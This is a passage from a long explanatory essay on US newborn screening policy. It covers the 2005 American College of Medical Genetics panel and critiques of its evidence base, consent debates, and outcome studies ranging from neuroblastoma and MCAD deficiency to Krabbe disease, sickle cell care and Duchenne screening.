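The college counted 1,200 points or more as a high score and anything under 1,000 as a low one. The lowest-scoring condition on either list was citrullinaemia type II, with 1,001. This inherited disorder raises the level of citrulline, an amino acid that MS/MS measures, as does citrullinaemia type I, a core condition. Type II therefore qualified for the 200 multiplex points and the 50 points for a shared marker. Assuming it received full credit for both, it would have scored 751 without them.

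The condition would still have gone on the secondary list with 751 points, because the score was only the first stage. In the second, the college summarised the published evidence on each condition, asked at least two specialists to check the summary, and applied a decision tree. A high-scoring condition joined the core only if it had an effective treatment and a well-understood natural history. The college moved six of the 35 provisional core conditions to the secondary list at this stage, but still wanted states to report them. The tree also admitted lower-scoring conditions to the secondary list if a multiplex test could detect them, even though multiplex detection had already earned them points in the first stage. No low-scoring condition entered that way in 2005. But the college rejected 23 of the 30 excluded conditions only because they had no reliable test, and many of those could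 qualify once someone developed one.

### The secondary conditions

Twenty of the 25 secondary conditions are hard to avoid because a laboratory has to tell them apart from a core condition. The other five are on the list only because MS/MS can detect them. For one of these, dienoyl-CoA reductase deficiency, doctors had reported only one case worldwide, and nobody could be sure the defect had caused that child's illness. By November 2008, 16 states required a test for it.

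Laboratories could set their software to ignore unwanted signals, but by 2005 the college was urging them to record the full profile and report what they found. It argued that the profile helps laboratories interpret results for the core conditions, and that early information about an untreatable disease can help families and researchers. Its experts also felt strongly that nobody should keep a serious abnormality secret from the child's doctor and parents. Germany's government, by contrast, approved screening for fourteen disorders and ordered laboratories to disregard any others that turned up.

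A screening test can correctly detect a condition when no one knows whether it will harm the child. In 2000 Wisconsin began screening for 2-methylbutyryl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency, later one of the secondary conditions, when doctors had described only five cases worldwide. Some of those patients had severe disabilities. Over the next six years the state found 27 babies with the deficiency, all but one of them born to Hmong parents. Doctors put most of them on a low-protein diet, which families followed unevenly. By 2007 all the children were healthy. The diet may have protected them, or they may never have needed one, like most children with histidinemia.

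In a state that screens for both core and secondary conditions, parents get the same telephone call about either kind. The President's Council on Bioethics observed that the distinction makes no practical difference to these families.

### The Task Force critique

States adopted the panel quickly. By November 2008 all of them screened for at least 26 of the 29 core conditions, and 44 screened for all 29. The federal health secretary accepted the college's list that year, and in 2010 it became the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel (RUSP), according to the college's timeline in *Newborn Screening* (2025). States are not required to follow the RUSP.

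Virginia Moyer, Ned Calonge, Steven Teutsch and Jeffrey Botkin argued in *Expanding Newborn Screening* (2008) that the evidence did not support a compulsory panel of this size. They wrote on behalf of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades preventive care by the strength of the evidence for it. They objected first to the college's procedure. The college had invited no specialists in systematic review, which means methodically finding and appraising all the studies on a question. The full report came out for public comment months after advocacy groups had started promoting its recommendations. The college also required tests to have "appropriate" sensitivity and specificity without defining the word, although laboratories had little experience using many of the tests on whole populations.

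Their most revealing evidence came from the college's own appendix. The experts who checked each summary had also rated the research behind it on a scale from one to four. Level one meant well-designed randomised trials or diagnostic studies. Level three meant observational studies alone, and level four meant expert opinion, case reports and reasoning from basic principles. For 12 of the 29 core conditions, the experts' ratings were more than one level apart. One expert might choose level one, for example, and another level three. Because they were judging the same literature by the same definitions, these gaps meant that a rating depended heavily on which expert the college asked.

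Moyer and colleagues then estimated what grades the core conditions would get on the Task Force's scale. They expected a few to get an A or B, which requires at least fair evidence that benefits outweigh harms, and perhaps a few more to get a C, which means benefits and harms are too closely balanced to justify a general recommendation. They expected most to get an I, for insufficient evidence.

This was an informed guess, and the four said they had not carried out full reviews. An I rating does not mean that screening fails to help. They thought good cases could be made for PKU and MCAD deficiency, and they did not claim that the other conditions were harmless or untreatable. They argued that a state that makes a test compulsory for every newborn should have at least as much evidence as a doctor who offers a test to a consenting patient.

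### Screening without proven treatment

Rodney Howell, a paediatrician, answered an earlier round of these criticisms in 2006. He had sat on the steering committee for the college's project and chaired the federal advisory committee that endorsed its panel, so he was defending his own work. He compared the critics to the opponents of PKU screening in the 1960s. A generation of adults with PKU had normal intelligence because states had gone ahead with screening. Howell conceded that some of the core disorders lacked controlled trials. But he wrote that if untreated babies faced grave illness or death and a treatment had some effect, any prudent doctor would tell the parents about it.

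Many of the conditions are so rare that a state that insisted on large randomised trials would never screen for them, which supports Howell's position. Botkin told the President's Council in a 2006 session, *Newborn Screening for Genetic Disorders/Diseases*, that about 12 of the 29 core conditions affect fewer than 1 baby in 100,000. About four million babies are born in the United States each year, so each of these conditions affects fewer than about 40 of them. The CDC estimated that for nine of the disorders MS/MS detects, screening the whole country would find 15 cases or fewer a year.

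The critics were asking for less than that. Grosse and colleagues wanted independent reviews with methods adapted to rare diseases, and gave cystic fibrosis as an example. There, seven experts, including clinicians, ethicists and an economist, had assessed the available studies, and the CDC concluded that the moderate benefit and low risk justified screening. Howell's prudent doctor is treating a sick child who has already been diagnosed. The duty to treat that child does not settle whether a state should test millions of others to find more like them. PKU was also not the only precedent. In the 1970s New York began screening for adenosine deaminase deficiency and Oregon for alpha-1-antitrypsin deficiency, and both states stopped when they could see no clear benefit.

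Two senior federal officials went further than Howell. Duane Alexander directed the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, and Peter van Dyck headed the bureau that had commissioned the college's report. In 2006 they attacked the "dogma" that states should screen only for diseases with an effective treatment. They argued that this rule keeps the other diseases untreatable, because without screening doctors meet affected children only after symptoms appear, too late to test a treatment meant to prevent those symptoms. Alexander and van Dyck wanted states to screen for every medically significant genetic condition unless there was a specific reason not to.

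Screening had taught doctors that histidinemia was usually harmless, but only because some of the babies went untreated. Moyer and colleagues expected doctors to treat nearly every baby the new panel found. They still wanted states to collect long-term data, but warned that the results would be strongly biased. They also noted that the United States had a research network for childhood cancer but none for rare metabolic diseases, so finding more patients would not by itself produce trials. And they thought it ethically questionable to compel a test in order to recruit research subjects, something no state does with healthy children for cancer trials.

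In a separate paper, Botkin and other colleagues proposed that states run controlled pilot studies of each disorder, measuring harms as well as benefits, before deciding whether to test every newborn. For the rarest conditions, even a pilot covering several states might identify too few affected babies to give a clear answer. That problem remains whichever side is right, and it makes it more important who bears the uncertainty.

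The college and its supporters also valued diagnosis for its benefits to the family. Parents of a child with a rare disease can spend a year or two going from clinic to clinic before anyone identifies it. Botkin acknowledged that they often have a second affected child in the meantime. *The Use of Whole Genome and Exome Sequencing for Newborn Screening* gives the example of mitochondrial trifunctional protein deficiency, which responds less well to early treatment, but for which screening spares families the search and lets them have genetic counselling. Some advocates also claimed that parents have a right to know about any genetic disease the laboratory can detect.

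Moyer and colleagues replied that the search for a diagnosis starts only when a child becomes ill. Doctors could test the child then, with fewer false positives. Waiting until then does not help parents who conceive again before their first child has symptoms. Knowing earlier could be very valuable to them, but other parents might not want to know, particularly when nobody can predict how severe the disease will be.

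Mary Ann Baily and Thomas Murray of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, described how screening itself can burden families. Some parents of healthy babies wait anxiously for a second test to clear them. Others organise their lives around a disease that never appears, or run up debts looking for a treatment that does not exist. The parents of healthy babies are by far the largest group. In 2007 American laboratories tested 3,364,612 babies for maple syrup urine disease and flagged 1,249, of whom 18 had it. Botkin told the President's Council on Bioethics that 5% to 10% of parents, and up to 20% in some studies, go on worrying after a false positive. At 5% to 10%, false positives for maple syrup urine disease alone would leave roughly 60 to 120 families with lasting worry in a year. That may be justified if screening saves some of the 18 babies from death or brain damage, but it is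 much harder to justify if their families gain only an earlier diagnosis.

### Who should decide for the baby

Nearly all states had made screening compulsory on the grounds that a baby with PKU suffers brain damage if treatment starts even a few weeks late. Botkin asked the President's Council how a state could use the same justification for conditions where it could not show that screening had a clear benefit. Moyer and colleagues concluded that parents should decide whether to screen when the evidence is limited or equivocal. They thought parents should also decide on tests meant to help with future pregnancies, because adults normally choose what genetic information they want.

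Howell agreed that consent was desirable for poorly understood conditions, but thought it daunting to explain so many tests and their possible results. Botkin, too, said that new parents need rest and have a lot to learn before they go home, often within a day. But a programme can still work if it requires consent. In Maryland, which did require it, only a handful of parents refused each year. Parents may have wanted the tests, or most may have signed without thinking much about them.

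The President's Council on Bioethics recommended that states require tests only for conditions that meet the traditional criteria, including an effective treatment, and offer other tests in pilot studies with the parents' informed consent. Massachusetts already did much the same, but most states did not follow the recommendation. According to the National Academies' *Newborn Screening in the United States* (2025), most programmes have no formal opt-in, and some families never learn that their baby was tested.

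### Evidence reviews for new conditions

The federal advisory committee had endorsed the college's panel, but it wanted a different procedure for adding conditions. *Advancing the Current Recommended Panel of Conditions for Newborn Screening* (Green, Rinaldo and colleagues, 2007) describes that procedure. Doctors, researchers and parents' groups can nominate a condition by filling in a form. They must state how common the condition is, how it develops, how accurate the test is and how much early treatment helps, and they must cite their evidence and declare conflicts of interest. The committee considered data from pilot screening essential because it expected few randomised trials.

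Federal staff check that the form is complete, and the committee decides whether the condition is ready for review. A separate evidence group then searches for all the relevant studies and assesses their quality. Its members include experts in paediatrics, genetics, epidemiology and review methods, and the parent of an affected child. The group reports its findings without saying whether to add the condition, and the committee then makes that recommendation to the health secretary or asks for more research. This separates judging the evidence from deciding what to do about it, whereas the college had largely left both tasks to the same circle of specialists.

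According to the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL, 2026), the committee later based its votes on three reports. The first is the systematic review. The second estimates the upper and lower bounds of benefit and harm, which is useful when all the data come from a few dozen patients. The third assesses whether states could run the screening. A published decision matrix combines the size and certainty of the net benefit with the states' readiness. The chief outcome is health benefit to the screened child, so a cheap, accurate test can fail for lack of evidence that babies do better, and it no longer gets 200 extra points for being part of a multiplex run.

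But Green and colleagues designed the process for new conditions only. Grosse and colleagues had called for reviews of existing tests as well as proposed ones. Moyer and colleagues welcomed the reform and urged the committee to apply it to the current core list too. By July 2024 the RUSP had grown to 38 core and 26 secondary conditions. The federal list that the Health Resources and Services Administration (2024) issued that month still cites the college's report as the basis for its selection and includes citrullinaemia type II as a secondary condition. The government disbanded the committee in 2025.

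The 2005 core panel included 3-methylcrotonyl-CoA carboxylase deficiency, which early MS/MS programmes had unexpectedly found in healthy mothers. Later research found that it carries a low risk of symptoms. Washington State, which reviews evidence for itself, had left the condition off its panel. In late 2024 and early 2025 the state decided to align its process more closely with the federal list, so in December 2025 an advisory committee considered adding the condition (Washington State Board of Health, 2026).

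## What happened to the children: outcome studies from 2002 to the 2020s

When Washington State's advisory committee considered 3-methylcrotonyl-CoA carboxylase (3-MCC) deficiency in 2025, it could draw on two decades of outcome studies published after the American College of Medical Genetics wrote its list. Many of those studies are weak. By 2010, researchers had tested newborn screening in randomised trials for only one condition on the usual panels, cystic fibrosis. Nobody seemed to have studied outcomes at all for some widely screened conditions. Most of the useful evidence comes from comparing children in places that screened with children in places that did not. The largest such comparisons examined screening for a cancer, which laboratories looked for in urine without MS/MS.

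### Neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma is a tumour of immature nerve cells and one of the most common cancers of early childhood. Most of these tumours release breakdown products of catecholamines (adrenaline-like hormones), and a laboratory can measure these products cheaply in urine. Doctors cure about 90% of patients who fall ill before 18 months, but older children do much worse, so it seemed that finding the tumours earlier would save lives.

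Japanese doctors began testing six-month-old babies for neuroblastoma in Kyoto in 1973, and screening became national in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, reports that about 90% of families took part in 2001. In Kyoto, the survival rate of neuroblastoma patients rose from 17% to 72% after screening began.

Survival rates can rise like this even if screening saves no lives. A child diagnosed at two who dies at four has survived two years after diagnosis. If screening finds the same tumour at six months and the child still dies at four, that figure becomes three and a half years. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* uses the Japanese results to explain this error, called lead-time bias. Neuroblastoma adds a second problem, because some of the tumours disappear on their own. If 25 of 50 patients die, and screening then finds another 50 children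 whose tumours would have vanished, the survival rate rises from 50% to 75% although the same 25 children die. To avoid both errors, researchers have to count deaths among all the children in a population, diagnosed or not.

Two groups studied neuroblastoma screening by offering it in some places and not others. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, recalls that some North American doctors wanted to start screening widely in the 1980s without a proper study first. Woods and others offered the test to every baby born in Quebec over five years and compared them with children in parts of North America that did not screen. A second group offered it in six of Germany's sixteen states, at about one year of age, in case the Japanese had been testing too early to catch the dangerous tumours. Neither study assigned children to screening at random.

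| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age at test | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Children offered the test | About 477,000 | About 2.6 million |
| Share who took it | 91% at 3 weeks, 74% at 6 months | 61% |
| Neuroblastoma cases | 118, against 54.5 expected | 13.4 per 100,000 births, against 9.3 in unscreened states |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma per 100,000 | 4.8, against 3.3 to 5.3 in unscreened areas | 3.5, against 3.8 in unscreened states |

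Both groups published their first mortality results in 2002, which showed that screening had greatly increased diagnoses but had not reduced deaths. Berthold, Spix and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age*, reached the same conclusion with data from 20 years after the German programme ended.

*Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reports that in Germany, cancer that had spread widely was as common among screened children as in the unscreened states, at 3.7 and 3.8 cases per 100,000. If the test had been catching dangerous tumours early, fewer screened children should have reached that stage. Survival figures alone could have made the programme look like a success. Screening detected 149 tumours, and three of those children died, a survival rate of 98%. Another 55 children tested negative and were diagnosed later, and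 14 of them died, a survival rate of 75%.

Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening had overdiagnosed about 7 children per 100,000, which comes to roughly 100 of the 149. According to Woods, screening mostly failed to help children with dangerous tumours. Some of these tumours released too little catecholamine for the test to detect, some grew too fast for a single test to catch, and some resisted treatment even when small. Doctors also treated children whose tumours would have done no harm. The National Cancer Institute's evidence summary, *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, lists deaths from the complications of treatment among the harms. It also gives positive predictive values of 52% in Quebec and 8.4% in Germany. Quebec's laboratories were far better at avoiding false positives, but screening there did not reduce deaths.

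Japan's health ministry convened a committee in May 2003, and three months later the committee recommended halting screening. The Japanese evidence was mixed. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* found that the rate of neuroblastoma between the ages of one and four was less than half as high in screened children as in unscreened children. A study group funded by the ministry found 72% fewer deaths among children who had taken part. But only about 10% of children had not taken part, and they may have been more likely to die of any cause. The group planned to check this by comparing deaths from all causes, but according to Katanoda, the ministry would not give it access to death certificates for that purpose. The Quebec and German studies do not have this weakness, because they compared whole regions and included families who declined screening.

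Ending the programme produced better evidence than running it, because deaths should have risen after 2003 if screening had been saving lives. The National Cancer Institute describes a study covering 1993 to 2014 in which diagnoses among infants fell sharply once screening stopped, while mortality hardly changed. Woods cites an estimate that, between 1989 and 2002, waiting for the trial results spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada unnecessary treatment and another 5,000 a false positive.

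### MCAD deficiency in Australia

Screening for MCAD deficiency has done much better in the same kind of comparison. From 1998, whether Australian babies had the MS/MS test depended on where they were born. Researchers followed tested and untested babies, along with children born before the test was introduced, to at least age four.

| | Screened | Not screened |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 460,000 | 1,535,000 |
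| Diagnosed with MCAD deficiency | 24 | 35 |
| Diagnoses per 100,000 babies | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Had a severe crisis or died before age four | 3 (1 death) | 23 (5 deaths) |
| Severe crises and deaths per 100,000 babies | 0.65 | 1.5 |

Among the diagnosed children, 13% of the screened group had a severe crisis, against 66% of the others. This comparison overstates the benefit of screening, as survival rates did for the neuroblastoma programme, because screening found more than twice as many cases per 100,000 babies and some of the extra children would never have fallen ill. Dividing by all the babies in each group removes the problem. On that basis, screening cut severe crises and deaths by 56%, which means about one fewer affected child for every 120,000 babies tested.

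The true effect may be larger. If MCAD deficiency was equally common in both groups, about 80 of the unscreened children had it, and doctors never diagnosed 45 of them. Some of those 45 may have died without anyone knowing why. But the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the whole difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from an 87% reduction to a 45% increase. In a larger set of 2.5 million births, with follow-up to the age of two, the estimated reduction was 74%, and the interval only just excluded no effect. The benefit was in preventing crises and deaths. The researchers gave psychological tests to 38 of the 52 surviving patients and found no significant difference in general ability between the screened and unscreened groups.

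A German study, *Reduced incidence of severe metabolic crisis or death in children*, dealt with the mild cases differently, by including only patients with two copies of the most common MCAD mutation. An excess of milder mutations in the screened group therefore cannot explain its result. Patients identified by screening had significantly fewer severe crises. The unscreened patients came from past records, and better emergency care may explain part of the difference, but the Australian study has different weaknesses and its results agree. Because the follow-up is cheap and safe, consisting of regular feeding and prompt help during illness, the two studies make a good case for the test.

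### The rest of the panel

The Australian researchers then studied the other conditions. Every metabolic clinic and screening laboratory in the country cooperated, and the researchers lost track of only three patients before the age of six. Leaving out PKU, they found inborn errors of metabolism in 70 of 461,500 screened babies and 116 of 1,551,200 unscreened ones, so screening again doubled the rate of diagnosis.

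The researchers excluded MCAD deficiency, the largely harmless disorders, and babies who became ill in the first five days, whom screening would usually be too late to help. Of the remaining children, 2 in the screened group had died or had a significant disability by the age of six (0.43 per 100,000 babies), against 21 in the unscreened group (1.35 per 100,000). The odds of death or disability were about three times as high without screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 13.3, so the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers argued that it would be significant if they counted the likely deaths and disabilities among unscreened children who were never diagnosed. That is reasonable, since some such children must exist, but the conclusion then depends on cases that nobody observed.

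The study's larger limitation is that it pools dozens of diseases. A big benefit for a few of them would produce the same total as a modest benefit for all, and the screened group had only two bad outcomes, too few to break down by disease. Even a national study of two million births could show only that the panel as a whole probably helped, not which conditions belonged on it.

Later studies have followed more patients but still lack a good comparison group. *Long-term Outcomes of Individuals With Metabolic Diseases Identified Through Newborn Screening* followed 306 German patients for a median of 6.2 years. Of these, 115 had PKU and the rest had diseases that carry a lifelong risk of metabolic crises. That risk varied by disease and remained despite screening. By then Germany had no unscreened children to compare them with.

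### Short-chain acyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency

Researchers can recognise overdiagnosis in groups but not in any one child. They see it when screening finds many more cases than doctors used to find from symptoms, without a matching fall in the number of sick children, or when relatives have the same condition but are perfectly well.

Short-chain acyl-CoA dehydrogenase (SCAD) deficiency affects an enzyme that helps break down shorter fatty acids than the MCAD enzyme does. Early reports described infants with seizures, poor growth and excess acid in the blood. The college scored it slightly above cystic fibrosis, and it entered the 2005 panel as a secondary condition. Laboratories detect it through butyrylcarnitine, one of the acylcarnitines that MS/MS measures.

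Then screening programmes began finding babies with SCAD deficiency who stayed healthy. Many of these babies had mutations that disable the enzyme, while patients diagnosed from symptoms mostly had two common variants that only slightly weaken it. About 7% of the population carry a pair of those variants. If a lack of the enzyme caused the illness, the babies should have been sicker than the patients. More likely, doctors had blamed the deficiency for unrelated illnesses, as they had with histidinemia.

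Adhikari, Currier and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic Analysis of Historical Cases with Positive Newborn Screens*, analyzed stored blood spots from 74 children whom California had diagnosed with SCAD deficiency between 2005 and 2013. Only 30 had the two rare variants that doctors now require for the diagnosis, while 31 had one and 13 had none. Specialists had seen the children and confirmed the condition by the standards of the time, so these were not simply false alarms on the first test. Clinics may have told many of the parents not to let their child go long without food and given them an emergency plan for every infection.

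A second test on the same blood spot, for ethylmalonic acid and related molecules, would have cleared about half of the 74 children before anyone telephoned their parents. That would be a real improvement, though Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge that even the 30 remaining children may not have a disease. *Prevalence and Mutation Analysis of Short-Chain acyl-CoA Dehydrogenase Deficiency* cites follow-up from Georgia, California and Illinois in which the children had no major health problems, and recent advice against giving them supplements. A severe lack of the enzyme might still add to the risk of some unidentified illness, which is worth researching but is a poor reason to test every newborn.

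### 3-MCC deficiency

3-MCC deficiency is harder to judge because a few of the children become dangerously ill. MS/MS programmes in North America, Europe and Australia have found it more often than any other disorder of its chemical family, which surprised doctors who had rarely seen it. A comparison of published case reports with German screening data suggested that fewer than 10% of affected people ever develop symptoms.

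In *3-methylcrotonyl-CoA carboxylase deficiency* (2012), Grünert, Stucki and colleagues collected records of 88 affected people. Most of these people's samples had come to their Zurich laboratory for confirmation. Newborn screening had identified 53 of the 88. Of these, 36 had no symptoms and 5 had had acute metabolic crises, including one who died at a few weeks old. Another nine people were mothers who learned that they had the condition only because their babies' blood spots were abnormal. Most were well, but one had already had several crises and a stroke. Neither the mutation nor the level of the marker predicted who would fall ill. Doctors may have been more likely to send a specialist laboratory samples from worrying cases, so the true risk could be lower than these figures suggest.

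A programme therefore has to choose between alarming many families for the sake of a few and leaving those few to be diagnosed in a crisis. Gragnaniello, Gaiga and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Impact of Newborn Screening for 3-Methylcrotonyl-CoA Carboxylase Deficiency*, argue for screening. Their centre in Padua tested 336,668 babies and flagged 62. Nine had the condition, and another nine had high levels of the marker only because their mothers had it. One of the affected children had a crisis at age one, during an infection, and recovered quickly on intravenous glucose. Five needed carnitine supplements. Gragnaniello and colleagues are confident that the child in crisis benefited from the diagnosis, and they may be right, but a hospital would also give glucose to an undiagnosed child with low blood sugar. The study had only nine affected children and no comparison group, so it cannot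 show how much worse they would have done without screening.

Calling a condition harmless too soon is also dangerous. Citrullinaemia type I, a core condition in the American panel, can kill newborns in its classical form. Among 610,000 babies in one German programme, four had this form and eight had raised citrulline without symptoms. Other children with the mild form have stayed well without treatment for up to 12 years. But doctors have recorded at least 11 women whose citrullinaemia was first discovered in a crisis during pregnancy or soon after giving birth, and one of them died. A study that ends when the children are six cannot detect such crises. Some people with a mild form may need a warning decades later even though they need no treatment as children.

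### What a positive result does to parents

Most families who get a positive result have a healthy baby, and researchers have disagreed about how much these false positives hurt them. A 2006 review found that parents had more stress and anxiety even after doctors had cleared the child, though less if someone had explained newborn screening to them properly. The same research group later reported that parents generally tolerated false positives and that their babies used no more health care than other babies, which contradicted one of the group's earlier findings. In the British review *Expanded newborn screening*, Burton and Moorthie (2010) found some evidence of stress and of strain between parent and child, but expected the effects to be manageable.

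These studies suggest that the harm is usually modest and that a minority of families bear most of it, which is consistent with Botkin's figure of 5% to 10% of parents with lasting worry. Parents may accept the worry of a false alarm for MCAD deficiency because that test prevents deaths, but this does not mean they accept the same worry for SCAD deficiency.

The Padua group surveyed 14 parents of children with 3-MCC deficiency. On a scale of one to ten, the median rating for anxiety after the first result was 10 among mothers and 7.5 among fathers. Many described the first telephone call as the worst part, because the doctor used technical language or could not say what the disease was. "Without explanations, you start imagining the worst," one father said. By the latest visit, the effect on daily life had fallen to 3 for mothers and 1 for fathers, and all the parents thought the test useful.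 They answered during a visit to the team treating their children, which may have made their answers more favorable. Still, a better first call would take little effort and would also help the families of healthy babies, since nobody knows at that stage which babies are healthy.

### Krabbe disease in New York

For Krabbe disease, the treatment itself could cause harm. People with this inherited disorder lack an enzyme needed to maintain myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Babies with the early infantile form seem healthy for a few months, then lose their abilities and usually die by about age two. In 2005 doctors reported that newborns given umbilical cord blood transplants before they had symptoms did far better than infants treated afterwards. The doctors had found the newborns through affected relatives. In 2006 New York became the first state to screen every baby for the disease.

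In the first eight years the state tested almost two million babies and found five with the early infantile form. Four had transplants. Two of them died of complications, and two survived with moderate to severe developmental delay. The fifth child did not have a transplant and died of the disease. Five children are too few to measure how well transplants work, and all five would probably have died without treatment. But a transplant can itself kill a baby who still looks well, and the results were much worse than the 2005 report had led people to expect.

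The programme also identified 46 healthy children at moderate or high risk of developing Krabbe disease later, perhaps in adulthood. Their parents had to watch for symptoms that might never appear, without knowing when a transplant would be worth the risk. The state had set out to find cases that begin in infancy, and nobody had planned for these families.

Laboratories have since added a second test, which measures psychosine, a toxic substance that builds up in the infantile form, and lets them identify the babies in immediate danger. This test solves much of the problem of the 46 children, but it can make the transplant safer only by saving time. The federal government added Krabbe disease to the RUSP in 2024, limited to the infantile form.

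### Sickle cell disease and the care that did not arrive

The treatment for sickle cell disease was never in serious doubt. The disease deforms red blood cells and damages the spleen, which leaves small children open to sudden, fatal infections. Laboratories detect it by separating the types of haemoglobin in the blood spot, so they don't need the MS/MS panel. In 1986 an American trial randomly assigned 215 young children with sickle cell anaemia to daily penicillin or a placebo. Penicillin cut serious pneumococcal infections by 84%, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Three children in the placebo group had died of infection and none in the penicillin group. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for almost any metabolic condition on the panel, and it led states to screen for sickle cell disease.

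The children then needed penicillin every day for years. One study covered children with sickle cell anaemia in six states between 2005 and 2012, all insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Only 18% received at least 300 days' supply of antibiotics in a year. Prescription records can miss some doses, but hardly enough to explain so wide a gap. Many children also missed the yearly ultrasound scan of the arteries in the head that shows who is at high risk of stroke. A randomised trial showed in 1998 that regular transfusions prevent most of those strokes, but in 2019 fewer than half of Medicaid-insured children aged two to nine with sickle cell anaemia had the scan.

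A state could have an accurate test, a proven and inexpensive drug, and a complete list of the children who needed it, and still leave most of them without reliable protection. Adding more conditions to the screening panel would not have helped these children, but paying nurses to keep in touch with their families might have.

### Narrower panels and removals

Some countries waited for more evidence before adding conditions. Ozben (2012), in *Expanded newborn screening and confirmatory follow-up testing for inborn errors of metabolism*, noted that Britain and France each still screened blood spots for only five conditions or groups of conditions, while nearly every American baby was tested for more than 30. After a pilot study, England had added MCAD deficiency in 2007, and it had the instruments to screen for many more conditions.

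Burton and Moorthie reviewed the case for screening for five further conditions, including glutaric aciduria type I, homocystinuria and maple syrup urine disease. All five were treatable, and foreign programmes had by then produced evidence of better outcomes with early treatment. Burton and Moorthie recommended a large pilot study that would record whether each child had needed treatment. They conceded that officials might have to apply the usual criteria differently to diseases this rare. England began the pilot in 2012 and added four of the five conditions to its screening programme in 2015.

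The delay may have seriously harmed some children. Each of the five conditions affects between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 400,000 babies, or roughly two to seven a year in England, and those born before 2015 outside the pilot areas could be diagnosed only after they developed symptoms or because a sibling was affected. The delay also spared English parents telephone calls about SCAD deficiency. Late diagnoses and such calls both harm families, but only the children harmed by late diagnosis can be identified by name, which helps to explain why most countries' panels grow.

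Germany has screened for more conditions than Britain but has been strict about borderline ones. According to Gragnaniello and colleagues, Germany and Israel both leave out 3-MCC deficiency because they judge that screening for it does more harm than good. Italy treats it as a secondary condition, since its marker also reveals several diseases on the main list. The United States still counts it as a core condition.

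Screening programmes do sometimes remove tests. Japan stopped screening for histidinemia and neuroblastoma, and programmes in Australia and New Zealand have all stopped screening for SCAD deficiency. Each decision required years of follow-up on untreated children or a comparison with places that had never screened. Once every region screens and doctors treat every child they find, that evidence stops accumulating, and it becomes very hard to tell whether a test is useful. Removal is also harder when disorders share a marker. Adhikari and colleagues report that some programmes kept investigating high butyrylcarnitine, the marker for SCAD deficiency, because it can also indicate two other disorders. As of 2020, 28 American states still required screening for SCAD deficiency, and another eight reported it when they found it incidentally.

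The federal list has only grown. By July 2024 the government had added nine core conditions to the original 29 and removed none.

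## Duchenne muscular dystrophy: added to the US list in December 2025 with the timing of treatment unsettled

The US health secretary added Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle, to the federal newborn screening list on 16 December 2025. Laboratories screen for Duchenne by measuring a muscle enzyme called CK-MM, which takes a separate assay from MS/MS. The pressure to screen came more from new drugs and parents' organisations than from the ease of adding a condition to an existing test. As after the 2005 panel, people disagreed about whether to test every baby before anyone has shown that early treatment works better than treatment at the usual time.

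Duchenne affects about 1 boy in 5,000. The gene is on the X chromosome, so girls very rarely have the full disease, although some who carry one faulty copy have symptoms. Doctors know well how the disease progresses. According to *Newborn Screening for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2024), a set of progress slides from the Health Resources and Services Administration's (HRSA) evidence reviewers, boys start to fall and struggle with stairs between the ages of one and three, get a diagnosis at about five, and lose the ability to walk between about nine and fourteen. By 20, up to half need a ventilator and almost all have heart disease. Most die in their twenties or thirties.

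Duchenne is clearly harmful, unlike histidinemia, but it is still unclear what doctors can usefully do for a boy in the years between the heel prick and the usual age of diagnosis.

### The CK-MM test

Creatine kinase is an enzyme that helps cells supply energy, and CK-MM is its main form in skeletal muscle. Boys with Duchenne lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres as they contract. Without it the fibres tear easily and leak CK-MM into the blood, even in a newborn who seems well. In *Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Newborn Screening* (2019), Timonen, Lloyd-Puryear and colleagues evaluated a commercial kit for measuring the enzyme in dried blood spots. The kit is an immunoassay, in which antibodies attach to CK-MM and a label lets the laboratory measure how much has bound. Several of the researchers worked for PerkinElmer, the kit's manufacturer.

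Like MS/MS, the kit runs on an instrument that some laboratories already own. Iowa's state laboratory uses that instrument to test for cystic fibrosis and three other conditions, according to Anderson's *Duchenne Newborn Screening*, a presentation for the charity Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD).

Birth strains a baby's muscles, so healthy newborns also have high CK-MM for a few days. A laboratory therefore needs different cutoffs for different ages. New York's pilot programme used these, in nanograms per millilitre:

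| Baby's age when the nurse takes the sample | Borderline result | Result that leads to referral |
|---|---|---|
| Under 48 hours | 1,990 | 4,000 |
| 48 to 71 hours | 1,430 | 4,000 |
| 72 to 167 hours | 571 | 860 |
| 168 hours or more | None | 571 |

A baby with a reading of 1,000 would pass the screen on the second day of life but need to see a specialist on the fourth. Birth weight, heat and humidity also affect the result.

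*Newborn screening for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Tavakoli, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) reports on the two-year New York pilot, and *Two years of newborn screening for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Kucera, Boyea and colleagues, 2024) reports on one in North Carolina. New York had many borderline results at first. Researchers then found that babies with false positives also had more thyroid-stimulating hormone than babies with the disease. Using the ratio between this hormone and the substance the screen measures, much as laboratories use the ratio between phenylalanine and tyrosine for PKU, removed 93% of the 233 borderline results they could check. In Anderson's chart of the screening sequence, 296 of 36,781 babies go on to the second step and 21 to DNA testing. At the reviewers' estimate of 17 to 30 cases per 100,000 boys, three to six of the 36,781 would have Duchenne. Most of the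 21 would not have it, but few families would be alarmed for each case found.

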